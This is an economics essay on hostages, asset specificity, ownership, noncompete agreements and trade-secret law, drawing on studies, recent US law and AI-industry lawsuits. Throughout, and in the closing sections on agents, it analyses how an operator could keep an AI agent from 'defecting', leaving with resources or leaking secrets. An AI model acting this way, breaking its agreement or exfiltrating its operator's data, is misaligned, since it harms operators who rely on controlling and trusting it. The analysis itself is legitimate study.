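Parties sometimes deliberately make their own assets less useful elsewhere. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such commitments to an army burning its bridges so that it has to fight on. *Specificity Revisited* (Ellman, 2005) gives examples that include franchisors holding the lease on their franchisees' premises and companies adopting narrow strategies. Williamson's explanation applies when the parties cannot commit to future trade by contract, and Ellman asks why they would still choose specificity when they can.

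In his example, a boss and an employee work together for two periods. In the first, the employee can make a high effort at a cost of 8 or a low effort at no cost. High effort is worth 5 to the boss immediately and raises the value of the employee's work in the second period from 10 to 16. Its total value is therefore 11, more than it costs, so the two would like it to happen. But no contract can describe effort or quality. If they negotiate the second period's pay only when that period arrives, even an employee with all the bargaining power gets 16 after high effort and 10 after low effort, and the difference of 6 doesn't cover the cost of 8.

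They can do better by agreeing in advance that the boss may keep the employee on at a wage of 16. The boss is barely willing to do this after high effort and refuses after low effort, when the work is worth only 10. An employee who has slacked then earns 9 elsewhere. High effort therefore earns the employee 16 instead of 9, an incentive of 7, which is still 1 less than the effort costs. A noncompete agreement that cuts the employee's outside earnings from 9 to 0 raises the incentive to 16. The employee works hard and stays, so the boss never has to enforce the noncompete.

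Damages do not have this effect. Suppose an employee whom the boss turns away had to pay the boss 9. The employee would again get 0 after low effort, but the boss would now gain 9 by refusing to keep even a hard worker, and so would pay at most 7 to keep one. The incentive to work hard would be 7 − 0 = 7, the same as without damages. Ellman shows more generally that the incentive depends on how much the sum of the two outside payoffs falls, whichever side bears the loss. Cutting the boss's outside payoff by 9 would have worked as well as the noncompete, because the boss could then credibly offer 25 to an employee who could earn 9 elsewhere.

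If the boss and employee can renegotiate, the incentive not to slack is weaker when the employee has more bargaining power, because an employee who slacked can still bargain for a share of the gains from staying. In the example, the noncompete works as long as the boss has at least a fifth of the bargaining power.

Ellman's employee depends on a contract that fixes the wage, and an AI agent could not enforce such a contract. The arithmetic of the outside payoffs still applies to an AI agent, because w and u enter the two-party condition only as a sum.

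Destroying value wastes nothing in these examples because the parties never separate. Real relationships can end through nobody's fault, as when Raub's employee falls ill, and a hostage that is destroyed at every separation is then wasted. This may be why real hostages tend to be modest, such as repayment of part of the training costs. Ellman expects parties to choose more specificity when their relationship is already stable, whereas economists usually argue that specificity makes a relationship stable. He adds that if the parties can lift a restriction after they separate, as they can with a noncompete, they avoid the waste, but the threat is less certain to work.

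Each side gets a larger share by improving its own alternatives and damaging the other's. Ellman therefore warns that a party with sole control over specificity may use it to increase its own share without improving anyone's incentives. An operator that designs its own agent's restrictions has that control.

Ellman tests his theory with data on franchising that Bercovitz published in 2000. A franchisee that gives poor service damages the whole brand, and he predicts broader noncompetes where that damage is greater. Bercovitz measured breadth by area and duration and found that noncompetes were broader where her proxy for the damage was higher, a relationship that was statistically strong. Noncompetes may also serve other purposes, such as protecting particular investments. Ellman argues that this explanation would most naturally predict the opposite pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation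 between two rough measures.

### Who owns the work

Ownership also affects how much a party gains by breaking its word. In Baker and colleagues' model, a supplier uses an asset to produce something each period, and the buyer promises a bonus for good work that no court can enforce. If the buyer owns the asset, it also owns the output, so it can renege by taking the work without paying the bonus. If the supplier owns the asset, a buyer that reneges still has to buy the work, at a bargained price halfway between what the work is worth to the buyer and what it is worth to someone else.

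Suppose an agent's work in one period is worth 30 to the operator if it is good and 26 if it is ordinary, and the operator promises an extra 4 for good work. If the operator owns the work, its temptation to break the promise is the full 4. If instead the agent owns the work and an outsider would pay 10 for it either way, the two would bargain to a price of 20 for good work and 18 for ordinary work. The agent already gets 2 more for good work through bargaining, so the agreement has to add only the other 2, and the two parties' combined temptation to break it is 2.

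If the outside value varies between 4 and 20, however, the bargained price can range from 15 to 25. The operator is tempted to drop the agreement when the outside value is low, and the agent is tempted to when it is high. Their combined temptation is 10, but it would still be 4 under the operator's ownership.

If both sides kept the agreement, the agent would do the same work for the same pay under either owner, so ownership affects only whether they keep it. Baker and colleagues conclude that when supply prices vary widely, it is efficient for the buyer's firm to own the asset. By the same logic, an operator has reason to own its agent's output if the agent's market is volatile. In a steadier market, the agent's ownership does more to keep the operator to the agreement. Owning the output also gives the agent a reason to spend effort making its work attractive to outsiders, even if the operator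 gains nothing, because a better outside price improves the agent's bargaining position.

### Joint ownership and the cost of a split

Under joint ownership, neither party can use an asset without the other's consent. Maija Halonen argued in 2002 that this could be the best arrangement for a long relationship because it is the worst for a short one. In her model, partners who fall out keep dealing with each other uncooperatively and do not change who owns what. They do worst under joint ownership, so it provides the harshest punishment for a breach. The trade-off is that the gain from breaching is also largest under joint ownership.

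The punishment works only if the partners cannot easily renegotiate ownership after a breakdown. Blonski and Spagnolo (2002), in *Relational Contracts and Property Rights*, explain that Halonen assumes ownership is too expensive to change at that point, whereas Baker and colleagues assume that the parties can change it for free. If they could, the partners would move to the ownership that suited them best, and the harsh punishment would disappear. Critics raised this objection to Halonen's result, and Blonski and Spagnolo accept it for the strategies she considered. However, they find that joint ownership can still be best if the partners may also choose unequal punishments that they would not want to renegotiate.

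Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, dispute the trade-off with a numerical example. One partner invests and the other only decides whether to stay. The best investment costs 9 and produces 26, a surplus of 17. The investing partner can also spend 3 to raise what he could earn outside the partnership, which adds nothing to its output. If he owns the asset, he does this and the surplus falls to 11. Under joint ownership this spending pays him too little, so he makes only the minimum investment and the surplus is 14. Joint ownership is therefore no longer the worst arrangement after a breakdown, so it is no longer the harshest punishment. By Halonen's reasoning the partners should now choose private ownership, which would sustain cooperation at discount factors of 1/4 and above, compared with 2/5 and above for joint ownership.

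Blonski and Herbold still favour joint ownership for patient partners, but for a different reason. In their model, partners separate after a breach and have to haggle over everything they own together, and the cost of haggling makes them less willing to split. If unlocking the locked balance of 8 uses up 1, the agent and the operator share only 7, and their combined temptation falls from 25 to 24. With a small adjustment to pay, the agreement just holds, because the 1 goes to lawyers or someone else instead of to either party.

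Blonski and Herbold's example of expensive haggling is Brexit, a separation that went ahead. Their argument may apply less to AI agents. If an agent and an operator could divide their assets in seconds, haggling would cost almost nothing and joint ownership would have almost no benefit.

### A third party as holder

In Ellman's model, a fine payable to a third party works as well as an equal amount of specificity, and it wastes nothing because someone receives the money. He nevertheless rules such fines out, as is standard in this literature. The running example suggests one difficulty with them. If a third party keeps the balance of 8 after a breach, the agent's and the operator's temptations add up to 17, but the third party gains 8 whenever the agent and the operator separate. It could therefore pay the operator to accuse the agent falsely. The third party and the operator would together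 gain 13, as much as the operator would gain by seizing the balance itself.

A holder that must either return the balance or destroy it gains nothing from a separation, but it could steal the money. Suppose the holder's discount factor is also 0.8 and all it would lose by stealing is its fee. Future fees then count 4 times over, so the fee would have to be at least 2 per period to match the balance of 8. If the agent and the operator pay this out of their joint surplus, the limit on their combined temptation falls from 24 to 16, which is below their actual temptation of 17. A more patient holder can be paid less. At a discount factor of 0.95, future fees count 19 times over, so a fee of about 0.42 is enough and the limit is about 22.

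A real holder, such as a bank, usually has more to lose than its fee, since it is a registered company that a cheated customer can sue. But the agent cannot sue, so the holder would risk less by siding with the operator against the agent than by cheating the operator. The agent therefore has more reason than the operator to care who the holder is.

### A test on Romanian companies

In *Caveat Venditor*, Murrell and Păun look for hostages in the contracts of Romanian companies, using a 2001 survey of 254 companies with at least 50 employees. The survey covered the investments on both sides of each transaction. Romania's legal system was weak and credit was scarce. Only 6 percent of buyers paid more than half the bill before delivery, so sellers usually had more money at risk.

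In their model, each side makes investments that would be worthless elsewhere, and without a detailed contract the two end up splitting the proceeds equally. If the seller has committed 10 and the buyer nothing, the seller ends up 5 worse off than under the original terms. If the buyer has committed 6, the seller ends up only 2 worse off. The seller would insist on a detailed contract that cost 5 to draw up in the first case but not in the second, because the buyer's investment serves as a hostage and replaces some of the contract.

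The contracts fitted this pattern: they were more detailed when the seller had invested more in the relationship, and less detailed when the buyer had. This asymmetry doesn't show up in an ordinary regression, only with methods that allow for companies choosing their investments and contracts together. Murrell and Păun's model predicts that an ordinary regression would hide the effect, which counts in the model's favour, but the finding still depends on those methods. The survey measured how detailed contracts were, not how often anyone broke them, so it indicates that sellers treated a buyer's investment as protection, but not how well it protected them.

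## Noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement bars a departing worker from joining or starting a competing business for a set time, often within a set area. In Ellman's example, a noncompete gave an employee a reason to work hard, but companies mostly say they use noncompetes to protect trade secrets, client lists and spending on training. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) estimated from a survey that about 18 percent of American workers had a noncompete.

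Courts have long been suspicious of noncompete agreements. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) describes the earliest recorded case, in England in 1414, when an employer asked a court to keep a former dyer from working in the same town for six months. The judge threatened to jail the employer for asking. The economist Evan Starr explains that most American states have since enforced noncompetes case by case, weighing the harm to workers and competition against the employer's need to protect its business.

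### What the clause takes away

Like the legal ban on printing for publisher C, a noncompete lowers w without making the worker's knowledge any less useful to a competitor, and w rises again when the clause expires.

A temporary restriction can keep an agreement going. In the running example, defecting is worth 54 and staying is worth 50. Suppose a noncompete cuts w from 6 to 2 for one period after the agent leaves. The agent loses 4 next period, which is worth 3.2 today, so defecting is still worth 50.8 and the agreement fails. If the noncompete lasts two periods, the loss is worth 5.76 today, so defecting is worth only 48.24 and the agreement holds. A milder restriction that cut w only from 6 to 5 would have to last forever.

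Employers also use several related clauses, which affect the worker in different ways.

| Clause | What the worker may do | What the worker loses | What the employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Work outside the restricted industry or area | The best-paid use of existing skills, for a time | Less competition |
| Nonsolicitation | Join a competitor, but not approach the old employer's customers or staff | Income that depends on those contacts | Its customers and staff |
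| Garden leave | Work elsewhere after a paid notice period | Time | Time, at the cost of a salary |
| Forfeiture | Compete | Deferred pay or benefits | The money |
| Repayment | Leave for any job | A sum owed for training or a bonus | The money |

Garden leave hardly lowers w, because the worker still collects a salary. It mainly lowers d, the one-time gain from defecting, because what the worker knows about the employer's plans goes out of date during the wait. Forfeiture and repayment clauses transfer money from a departing worker to the employer. They have the same weakness as the balance that the operator seizes in the earlier example, because the employer profits from finding that the worker broke the terms.

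### Michigan's accidental experiment

Workers who sign noncompetes differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups shows little about the effect of the clause. Marx and colleagues instead studied a change in Michigan law. The state had made noncompetes void in 1905, and it repealed that statute in March 1985 as part of a general reform of competition law. Noncompetes did not appear in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis, and two Michigan lawyers told the researchers that the change surprised the profession.

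The researchers followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change in Michigan or in ten other states that they classed as not enforcing noncompetes. They counted a move whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers. After 1985, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers than inventors in the other states. The drop was larger for specialists in narrow fields and for inventors whose patents mostly built on their own employer's patents.

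Michigan inventors moved more often than before, but the increase was smaller than in the other states. In the 2009 version of the study, their rate of moving rose from 7.18 to 8.98 percent, while the rate in the other states rose from 7.95 to 10.80 percent. Michigan's raw rate therefore fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. The estimate of 19.8 percent depends on the researchers' statistical controls, especially for the car industry, where inventors moved more after 1985.

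Legal critics have challenged the study's premises. The 1985 act kept the old statute in force for existing contracts, and Michigan courts still refused to enforce noncompetes signed before the change. Employers therefore needed new signatures, so the effect should have built up slowly. Instead, the study found a strong effect in the early years that later weakened. The critics also say that eight of the ten comparison states enforced reasonable noncompetes, and that the whole difference amounts to 100 to 200 moves a year.

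The objection to the comparison states is less serious, because those states only need to have kept their laws unchanged, whatever the laws were. The timing of the effect is harder to explain. One of the Michigan lawyers recalled that judges enforced noncompetes strictly at first and then grew tired of them. That might explain why the effect later weakened, but not why it was strong early on, when few inventors had an enforceable contract.

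The same objection applies to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), which also relies on the 1985 change. It found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries and those who switched earned less. Both findings would make sense if noncompetes pushed people into work where their knowledge was worth less.

Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that noncompetes reduce job changes, though sometimes only slightly. Young (2024), in *Noncompete Clauses, Job Mobility, and Job Quality*, found that Austria's ban on noncompetes for low earners raised the yearly rate of job changes by 0.3 percentage points, or 2 percent.

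### A field experiment with 14,000 job offers

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) randomly varied the noncompete clause in contracts. Working with an investment company, Firm A, they emailed about 14,000 freelance recruiters, offering either $25 or $60 an hour to review résumés for a vacancy. Some contracts had no noncompete, some had one on page 7, and some had one on page 1, which the email mentioned and the recruiter had to sign separately. The noncompete barred competing work anywhere in the United States for six months. Every contract also contained a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids sharing confidential information but leaves the worker free to join a competitor.

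Few recruiters noticed the noncompete clause when it was on page 7. Half of those who opened the contract spent about two seconds on that page, and a third skipped it. Recruiters were 15 percent less likely to sign when the clause was on page 1 than when the contract had no noncompete.

About four weeks after the work ended, a competitor, Firm B, offered the same people a similar job. Noncompetes had no detectable effect on how many accepted. After Firm A sent them the usual reminder of their obligations, however, having offered a contract with a visible noncompete cut later work for Firm B by 36 percent, and one with a hidden noncompete cut it by 52 percent. The effect was about as large among recruiters in states that do not enforce noncompetes.

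Firm A had agreed never to enforce the clause, but the recruiters didn't know this and stayed away from Firm B because they believed Firm A might enforce it. Cowgill and colleagues include such beliefs in their model. A worker multiplies the loss from an enforced noncompete by the perceived chance that the contract contains one and the perceived chance that the employer will enforce it, then subtracts the result from the job's value. In the running example, a permanent restriction that would cut w from 6 to 2 prevents defection only if the agent thinks it has at least a one-in-four chance of taking effect.

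The same model may explain why the hidden clause had the larger effect. People who sign a noncompete after reading it are more likely to doubt that anyone will enforce it. Making the restriction clearer therefore drove away some of the recruiters who would have respected it.

### Pay and training

Pay and job changes both increased after Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) and after Oregon banned them for hourly workers (Lipsitz and Starr, 2022). Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023) found the same pattern across many changes in state law. These studies measure the effects of changes in the law, so they include workers who never signed a noncompete. They support the earlier argument about an operator that confines its agent and then cuts its pay, because employers with more power to stop workers leaving appear to pay them less. Austria is a partial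 exception, since Young found no effect there on low earners' overall earnings growth.

In surveys, workers with noncompetes often earn more than those without, but employers choose whom to ask and may ask the workers they value most. Cowgill and colleagues' field experiment removed that choice by setting pay at random. Recruiters who accepted a noncompete had not insisted on the higher wage. Offering a noncompete reduced recruiters' earnings from the two firms by 12 percent if it was hidden and 17 percent if it was visible, and the researchers found no sign in the platform's records that other work replaced those earnings.

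The case for noncompetes is stronger on the employer's side. States that enforce them more strongly tend to have more employee training, and Jeffers (2024) found that stronger enforcement raised capital investment at companies that depend on skilled workers, though fewer new companies entered. Employers, like the investors in the hold-up argument, spend more when they expect to keep the return. The training evidence is weaker than the evidence on mobility because it comes from comparing states that differ in many other ways.

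### Less leaving or more cooperation?

An operator that confines its agent wants it to work honestly as well as to stay. Hardly any of the research on noncompetes measures how well people behave during the relationship, and the few existing findings are not very encouraging.

Orly Lobel and On Amir ran an online experiment with two rounds of small paid tasks. Participants who learned that they would be barred from the second round were much more likely to abandon the first. Critics replied that real employers can offset this effect with bonuses and promotions, and a later experiment that paid the restricted group more found no loss of effort. In the field experiment, recruiters with a visible noncompete seem to have done Firm A's task somewhat worse, though Cowgill and colleagues call their performance measures limited and imprecise.

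The same experiment also directly measured whether recruiters betrayed Firm A. They still had its confidential résumés and could complete Firm B's task by passing them on. The researchers had altered the text slightly so that they could recognise Firm A's copies. Only about 4 percent of the recruiters who finished Firm A's task shared one. Removing the noncompete made recruiters more likely to leave, but it did not increase sharing.

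Before the reminder, only 3 percent of recruiters without a noncompete had shared a résumé, so the clause had little sharing to prevent. The margin of error for recruiters who signed a visible noncompete is wide enough that the clause could have cut sharing by 1.5 percentage points, or half. Résumés are also easy to recognise and protect as secrets, and all the recruiters had promised confidentiality. In this experiment, a noncompete added little to a nondisclosure agreement, but the result might differ for a company with more valuable secrets.

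The closest thing to evidence of cooperation comes from medicine. Lavetti, Simon and White (2020) found that enforceable noncompetes encouraged doctors to refer patients to colleagues within their practice. Referring a patient is safer when the colleague cannot open a rival clinic next door. But the improvement was in the behaviour of the doctors who shared patients, and the study does not show that the restricted doctors worked harder or more honestly.

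The effect on cooperation might be weak because of the two-party condition from the previous section. Confining the worker lets cooperation withstand more temptation only if the worker loses more than the employer gains, and an employer usually gains when its former worker can't join a competitor.

Cowgill and colleagues assume in their model that a company with an effective noncompete gains more from it than workers expect to lose. If so, the noncompete raises the combined value of the company's and the worker's outside options, so it can strengthen the agreement between them only by reducing what the worker could gain from cheating.

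### The law at the end of 2026

In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, issued a nationwide ban on almost all employee noncompetes. A federal court in Texas blocked the ban that August, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to impose it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and, according to an overview in the National Law Review, has since pursued only individual cases, with little result.

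California, North Dakota and Oklahoma have long refused to enforce employee noncompetes, and Minnesota joined them in 2023. Some scholars credit California's refusal for the growth of Silicon Valley. Other states ban noncompetes only for workers who earn up to a set amount. Illinois bans them for workers earning $75,000 or less, a limit that rises to $80,000 in January 2027, and Tennessee has banned them since July 2026 for workers earning under $70,000.

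Washington has passed one of the broadest bans. From 30 June 2027, every noncompete there will be void, whenever the parties signed it. According to another article in the National Law Review, it will also be illegal for employers to threaten to enforce one or tell a worker that one applies. That would rule out reminders like Firm A's. Without those reminders, the noncompete had no measurable effect on whether recruiters went to work for Firm B. The ban also covers terms that make people repay or forfeit pay or benefits for taking another lawful job.

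California now restricts similar terms, known as "stay-or-pay" clauses. According to Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026), contracts signed since 1 January 2026 may not require workers to pay a debt to their employer or a training provider because the job ends, or charge them a penalty for leaving. Exemptions include certain tuition agreements and signing bonuses that meet set conditions. A worker can sue for at least $5,000. New York's Trapped at Work Act, in force since 19 December 2026, generally voids notes that require repayment if a worker leaves before an agreed date. The promise by Raub's employee to repay training costs after leaving early might now be unenforceable in either state.

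Delaware's courts have been more willing to enforce forfeiture. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a partnership agreement under which departing partners lost money if they competed, and it did not ask whether the restriction was reasonable.

Florida strengthened noncompetes in July 2025. Its CHOICE Act allows noncompetes and garden leave of up to four years for people whose base salary is more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. If an employer sues, the court must order the employee to comply during the case, and the employee can get the order lifted only by proving a defence with clear and convincing evidence. Courts can issue similar orders against the new employer. As of late October 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown had found no published Florida decision interpreting the act.

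Some states also limit noncompetes after a dismissal, because an employer could otherwise dismiss a worker and still keep them out of the market. Pennsylvania's 2025 law for health care workers bars enforcement against practitioners whom the employer dismissed. Texas voids a doctor's noncompete after a dismissal without good cause, and Virginia requires severance or another payment in such cases.

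Two bills in Congress would restore a national rule, at least in part. The Workforce Mobility Act, which senators reintroduced in June 2025, would ban most noncompetes but has not left committee. In October 2026, Representatives Ro Khanna and Anna Paulina Luna introduced the Workers' Right to Compete Act, which would ban noncompetes for people earning under $100,000, according to McGreevy (2026) in *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*. In Michigan, a 2025 bill would essentially bring back the ban that the state accidentally repealed forty years earlier.

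### From workers to agents

A court can enforce a noncompete by ordering a person not to work for a competitor. It can't do this to an AI agent, so any equivalent has to apply to the companies around the agent or the systems it uses.

A noncompete could restrict the agent's current operator. A company that supplies the model or the hosting could forbid its customer to run the agent anywhere else. This would stop the customer from moving the agent, but not an agent that left without the customer's help. In practice, it would protect the supplier from losing a customer.

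A noncompete would be easier to enforce against an agent's next host than against the agent, because the host is a company with assets and an address. Florida courts can issue orders against new employers, and a court could likewise forbid a rival host to run a particular agent. The host would have to know which agent it was running, however, and an agent can change its name more easily than a person can. Hosts in other countries might ignore the order. Rival hosts could agree to turn away each other's agents, but competition authorities might regard that as a cartel.

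That leaves technical access, meaning the accounts, keys and machines an agent needs to work. An operator can withdraw these without going to court. A technical restriction also stops an agent from leaving with the resource, even if the agent didn't expect it to. But it discourages defection only if the agent knows about it beforehand and believes it will work. The recruiters who skipped page 7 behaved as if they were free until the reminder arrived, and an agent that discovers the restriction only after defecting has already taken d.

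Noncompetes are also a poor fit for an agent's skills. Marx and colleagues contrast an ordinary C++ programmer, who can find work in an unrelated industry, with a speech recognition scientist, whose only likely employers are competitors. A noncompete restricts the scientist far more. An agent built on a general-purpose model is more like the programmer, so barring it from one industry would leave w almost unchanged. To lower w much, the operator would have to restrict nearly all paid work, a broader restraint than most courts would accept for a person.

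The new state laws protect workers and were not written with agents in mind, so an operator could confine an agent indefinitely, even one it had dismissed without cause. But the operator would have good reason to copy Pennsylvania's rule for dismissed practitioners and let the confinement lapse whenever it ends the relationship without a breach by the agent. The operator would then gain less from a separation, and an agent that had kept the agreement would still earn 6 outside.

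## Trade-secret law and knowledge that leaves with people

Trade-secret law usually lets a worker take a new job but forbids using the old employer's secrets there, whereas a noncompete keeps the worker out of a market even if they know nothing worth protecting. Trade-secret law mainly lowers d, because a worker who leaves cannot lawfully sell the secrets. It lowers w only to the extent that the new job depends on them. In California, where noncompetes are void, trade-secret law is one of the few tools an employer has left. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a legal commentary, reports 1,552 new federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024.

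### What the law protects

The owner of a trade secret can sue under state law or under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Most state laws follow a model statute from 1979, which 47 states had adopted by 2013, according to *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018). State and federal law have similar definitions of a trade secret: information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers information in any form, stored or not. Unlike a patent, a trade secret can last forever, but it loses protection if competitors discover it independently or work it out by taking a product apart.

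The owner must also prove misappropriation, meaning that someone wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that they were doing so. The conduct need not be illegal in itself. In 1970, for example, a court found that photographing an unfinished DuPont plant from a low-flying aircraft was misappropriation.

A worker's general knowledge is not a trade secret, but memorised information can be. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of California and other western states, applies the same test to facts an employee has memorised as to any others. Before the Civil War, according to Contigiani and colleagues, American courts presumed that workers owned their ideas, and treated only things like notebooks and equipment as the employer's property. Courts began extending the employer's rights to know-how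 in the 1890s, but a New York court still wrote in 1911 that it could not make a man who changed employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory".

The legal line between secrets and general knowledge differs from Becker's line between specific and general skills. Knowing which of a company's three databases to trust is a specific skill but hardly a trade secret, because no competitor would pay for it. The law protects next year's price list because it is valuable to a competitor. Trade-secret law therefore covers the kind of knowledge that a company benefits from confining.

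### PepsiCo v. Redmond

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's drinks business in California until November 1994, when he left for Quaker, which made the rival sports drink Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. PepsiCo sued within a week. According to the appeals court's opinion, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, PepsiCo argued that Redmond knew its plans for 1995, including its prices and the markets where it would spend extra to attack competitors, and that he could not help relying on them in his new job. PepsiCo did not claim that Quaker had stolen a formula or a list of distributors.

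Quaker answered that Redmond had promised in writing not to disclose other companies' secrets, and that its distribution system was too different from PepsiCo's for his knowledge to be useful. The court was not persuaded, because Quaker could use PepsiCo's plans to anticipate its moves without copying them. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the other team "playbook in hand". It held that an employer can prove misappropriation by showing that the new job will inevitably lead the employee to rely on its secrets, a rule known as the inevitable-disclosure doctrine.

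The court did not say that every move to a competitor meets this test. Two earlier employers had lost similar cases because they showed only that skilled people had gone to do similar work elsewhere. Redmond had also misled his superiors about whether he had accepted Quaker's offer. The trial judge concluded that he could not be trusted when his word would be the only practical evidence that he was not using the secrets. The appeals court accepted that Redmond might only have been seeking leverage in negotiations, but it deferred to the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses. If Redmond had been honest about leaving, he might have been free to start work.

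The order kept Redmond out of the job through May 1995 and barred him permanently from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. By June, competitors would probably have seen much of the 1995 plan in the shops. Like garden leave, the delay mainly lowered d and did not keep Redmond out of the industry permanently.

### Why some states reject the doctrine

The main objection to the inevitable disclosure doctrine is that the worker never agreed to the restriction. *The Doctrine of Inevitable Disclosure*, a law review note, defines it as a theory by which a court writes a noncompete that the employee did not sign. A California court made a similar point in 2020 when it ruled for Apple, the defendant, holding that suing former employees for using their own knowledge in a new job would amount to imposing a noncompete on them retroactively.

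Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018), a post on a legal blog, notes that the 2016 federal act lets each state decide whether to accept the doctrine. By the classification Contigiani and colleagues use, courts in seven states had ruled for it by 2010, starting with Illinois in Redmond's case, and courts in nine had ruled against it. A state's position on noncompetes does not determine its position on the doctrine. Florida's courts rejected the doctrine in 2001, although the state now favours signed noncompetes. Washington's courts accepted it in 1997, although the state has since passed a ban on noncompetes.

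A restriction that a court creates only afterwards gives the worker no reason to behave well beforehand, unless earlier rulings have made the risk known. The noncompete that recruiters missed on page 7 had the same weakness.

### What happened to inventors

Because states adopted the doctrine at different times, Contigiani and colleagues could compare inventors before and after a ruling with inventors elsewhere. They followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003 and counted their patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. Two to four years after a state adopted the doctrine, its inventors' output was 4 to 6 percent lower than expected from the comparison. When they compared Illinois only with seven nearby states, the drop was 7 percent. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the fifth year, when the sample included only about half as many affected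 inventors. Rulings against the doctrine, which left the law as it was, had no significant effect.

The researchers' estimate that total output also fell by about a quarter at the state level deserves little weight, because the estimated drop was just as large in states that had rejected the doctrine, where the law had not changed.

Some of the smaller effect reflects companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, which would lower the patent count without reducing innovation. But the researchers found a drop even where such secrecy was unlikely. They found no support for the idea that inventors became less productive because fewer job changes meant less mixing of ideas. The results fitted better with a loss of motivation, since inventors who can't easily move gain less from showing other employers how good they are. They acknowledge that they could not test these explanations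 sharply.

In Baker and colleagues' model, an agent's effort to impress outsiders may bring the operator nothing. But some of the effort inventors spent this way seems to have produced patents that others found useful. An operator that removes its agent's outside opportunities could lose similar work.

Contigiani and colleagues also cite evidence on the employers' side. Research by Ivan Png found that larger companies in technology-intensive fields spent more on research after their states adopted the model trade-secrets statute. A 2013 study by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found that laws against wrongful dismissal encouraged innovation by reducing the risk that employers would hold workers up. Both findings fit the hold-up argument.

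### Two suits against OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other secrets to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she noted that xAI had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct and had offered no facts to show that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets after they arrived.

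By June, xAI's amended case had narrowed to one recruiting presentation, in which a former engineer, Xuechen Li, allegedly disclosed methods that xAI had used to train its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed that version too, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She gave two reasons, according to Mondaq. First, xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, since a slide marked "confidential" could have an innocent explanation. Second, even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only received them. Unlawfully acquiring a secret requires active conduct, so a new employer is not liable merely because a candidate volunteers a former employer's secrets.

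xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees. Lin refused on 30 September, and Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports her finding that the claims had fallen short but were not "objectively specious".

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. The suit concerns hardware engineers rather than AI models, but it alleges the active conduct that xAI's suit lacked. According to Mondaq's summary of the claims, a former engineer, Chang Liu, allegedly kept an Apple laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple executive, allegedly told candidates to bring actual parts and prototypes to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and asked the court in August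 to dismiss the case, calling it speculative (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an order against OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, OpenAI then made a promise, enforceable by the judge, not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. The same day, OpenAI alleged that an employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

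Davila has since ordered OpenAI to hand over forensic images, interview guides and certain chat messages. But *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports that he postponed a decision on a category Apple called "Apple Originated Information" because he found its definition too vague, and gave Apple five days to propose a narrower one. An owner must identify a secret before a court will protect it, which is much easier to do for files than for what an engineer remembers.

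### Secrets and skill in an agent

If an agent passed its operator's trade secrets to a competitor, the operator might have nobody to sue. The federal definition of misappropriation refers to acts by a person, and an agent is not a person in law. The competitor is, but on Lin's reading it would not be liable merely for receiving what the agent volunteered. The operator would have to show that the competitor sought the information out, or used it while knowing or having reason to know where it came from. Technical control of the secrets therefore matters more with an agent than with an employee.

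Such control is easier when the agent's knowledge is in files. The model behind a typical commercial agent does not change as the agent works. The agent stores what it learns about the operator in memory that the operator can withhold or erase when the relationship ends. The agent then keeps its general skill but loses the operator's plans, whereas the court thought Redmond could not separate the two in his own head.

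Suppose the agent could gain 30 by defecting, and 5 of that is what a competitor would pay for the operator's secrets. If the agent can't take the secrets, d falls to 25 and defecting is worth 49. Staying is worth 50, so the agreement holds. Erasing the agent's memory at separation would not protect the secrets if the agent could send a copy elsewhere the day before, so the operator also has to control where the agent can send data while it is still working.

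Training is harder to undo. If the operator trains the model further on a year of customer-service records, the model may learn both how to calm an angry customer and which customers get secret discounts. Both kinds of knowledge are spread through the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers can store the extra training as a separate add-on, but removing it takes away the skill as well as the secrets.

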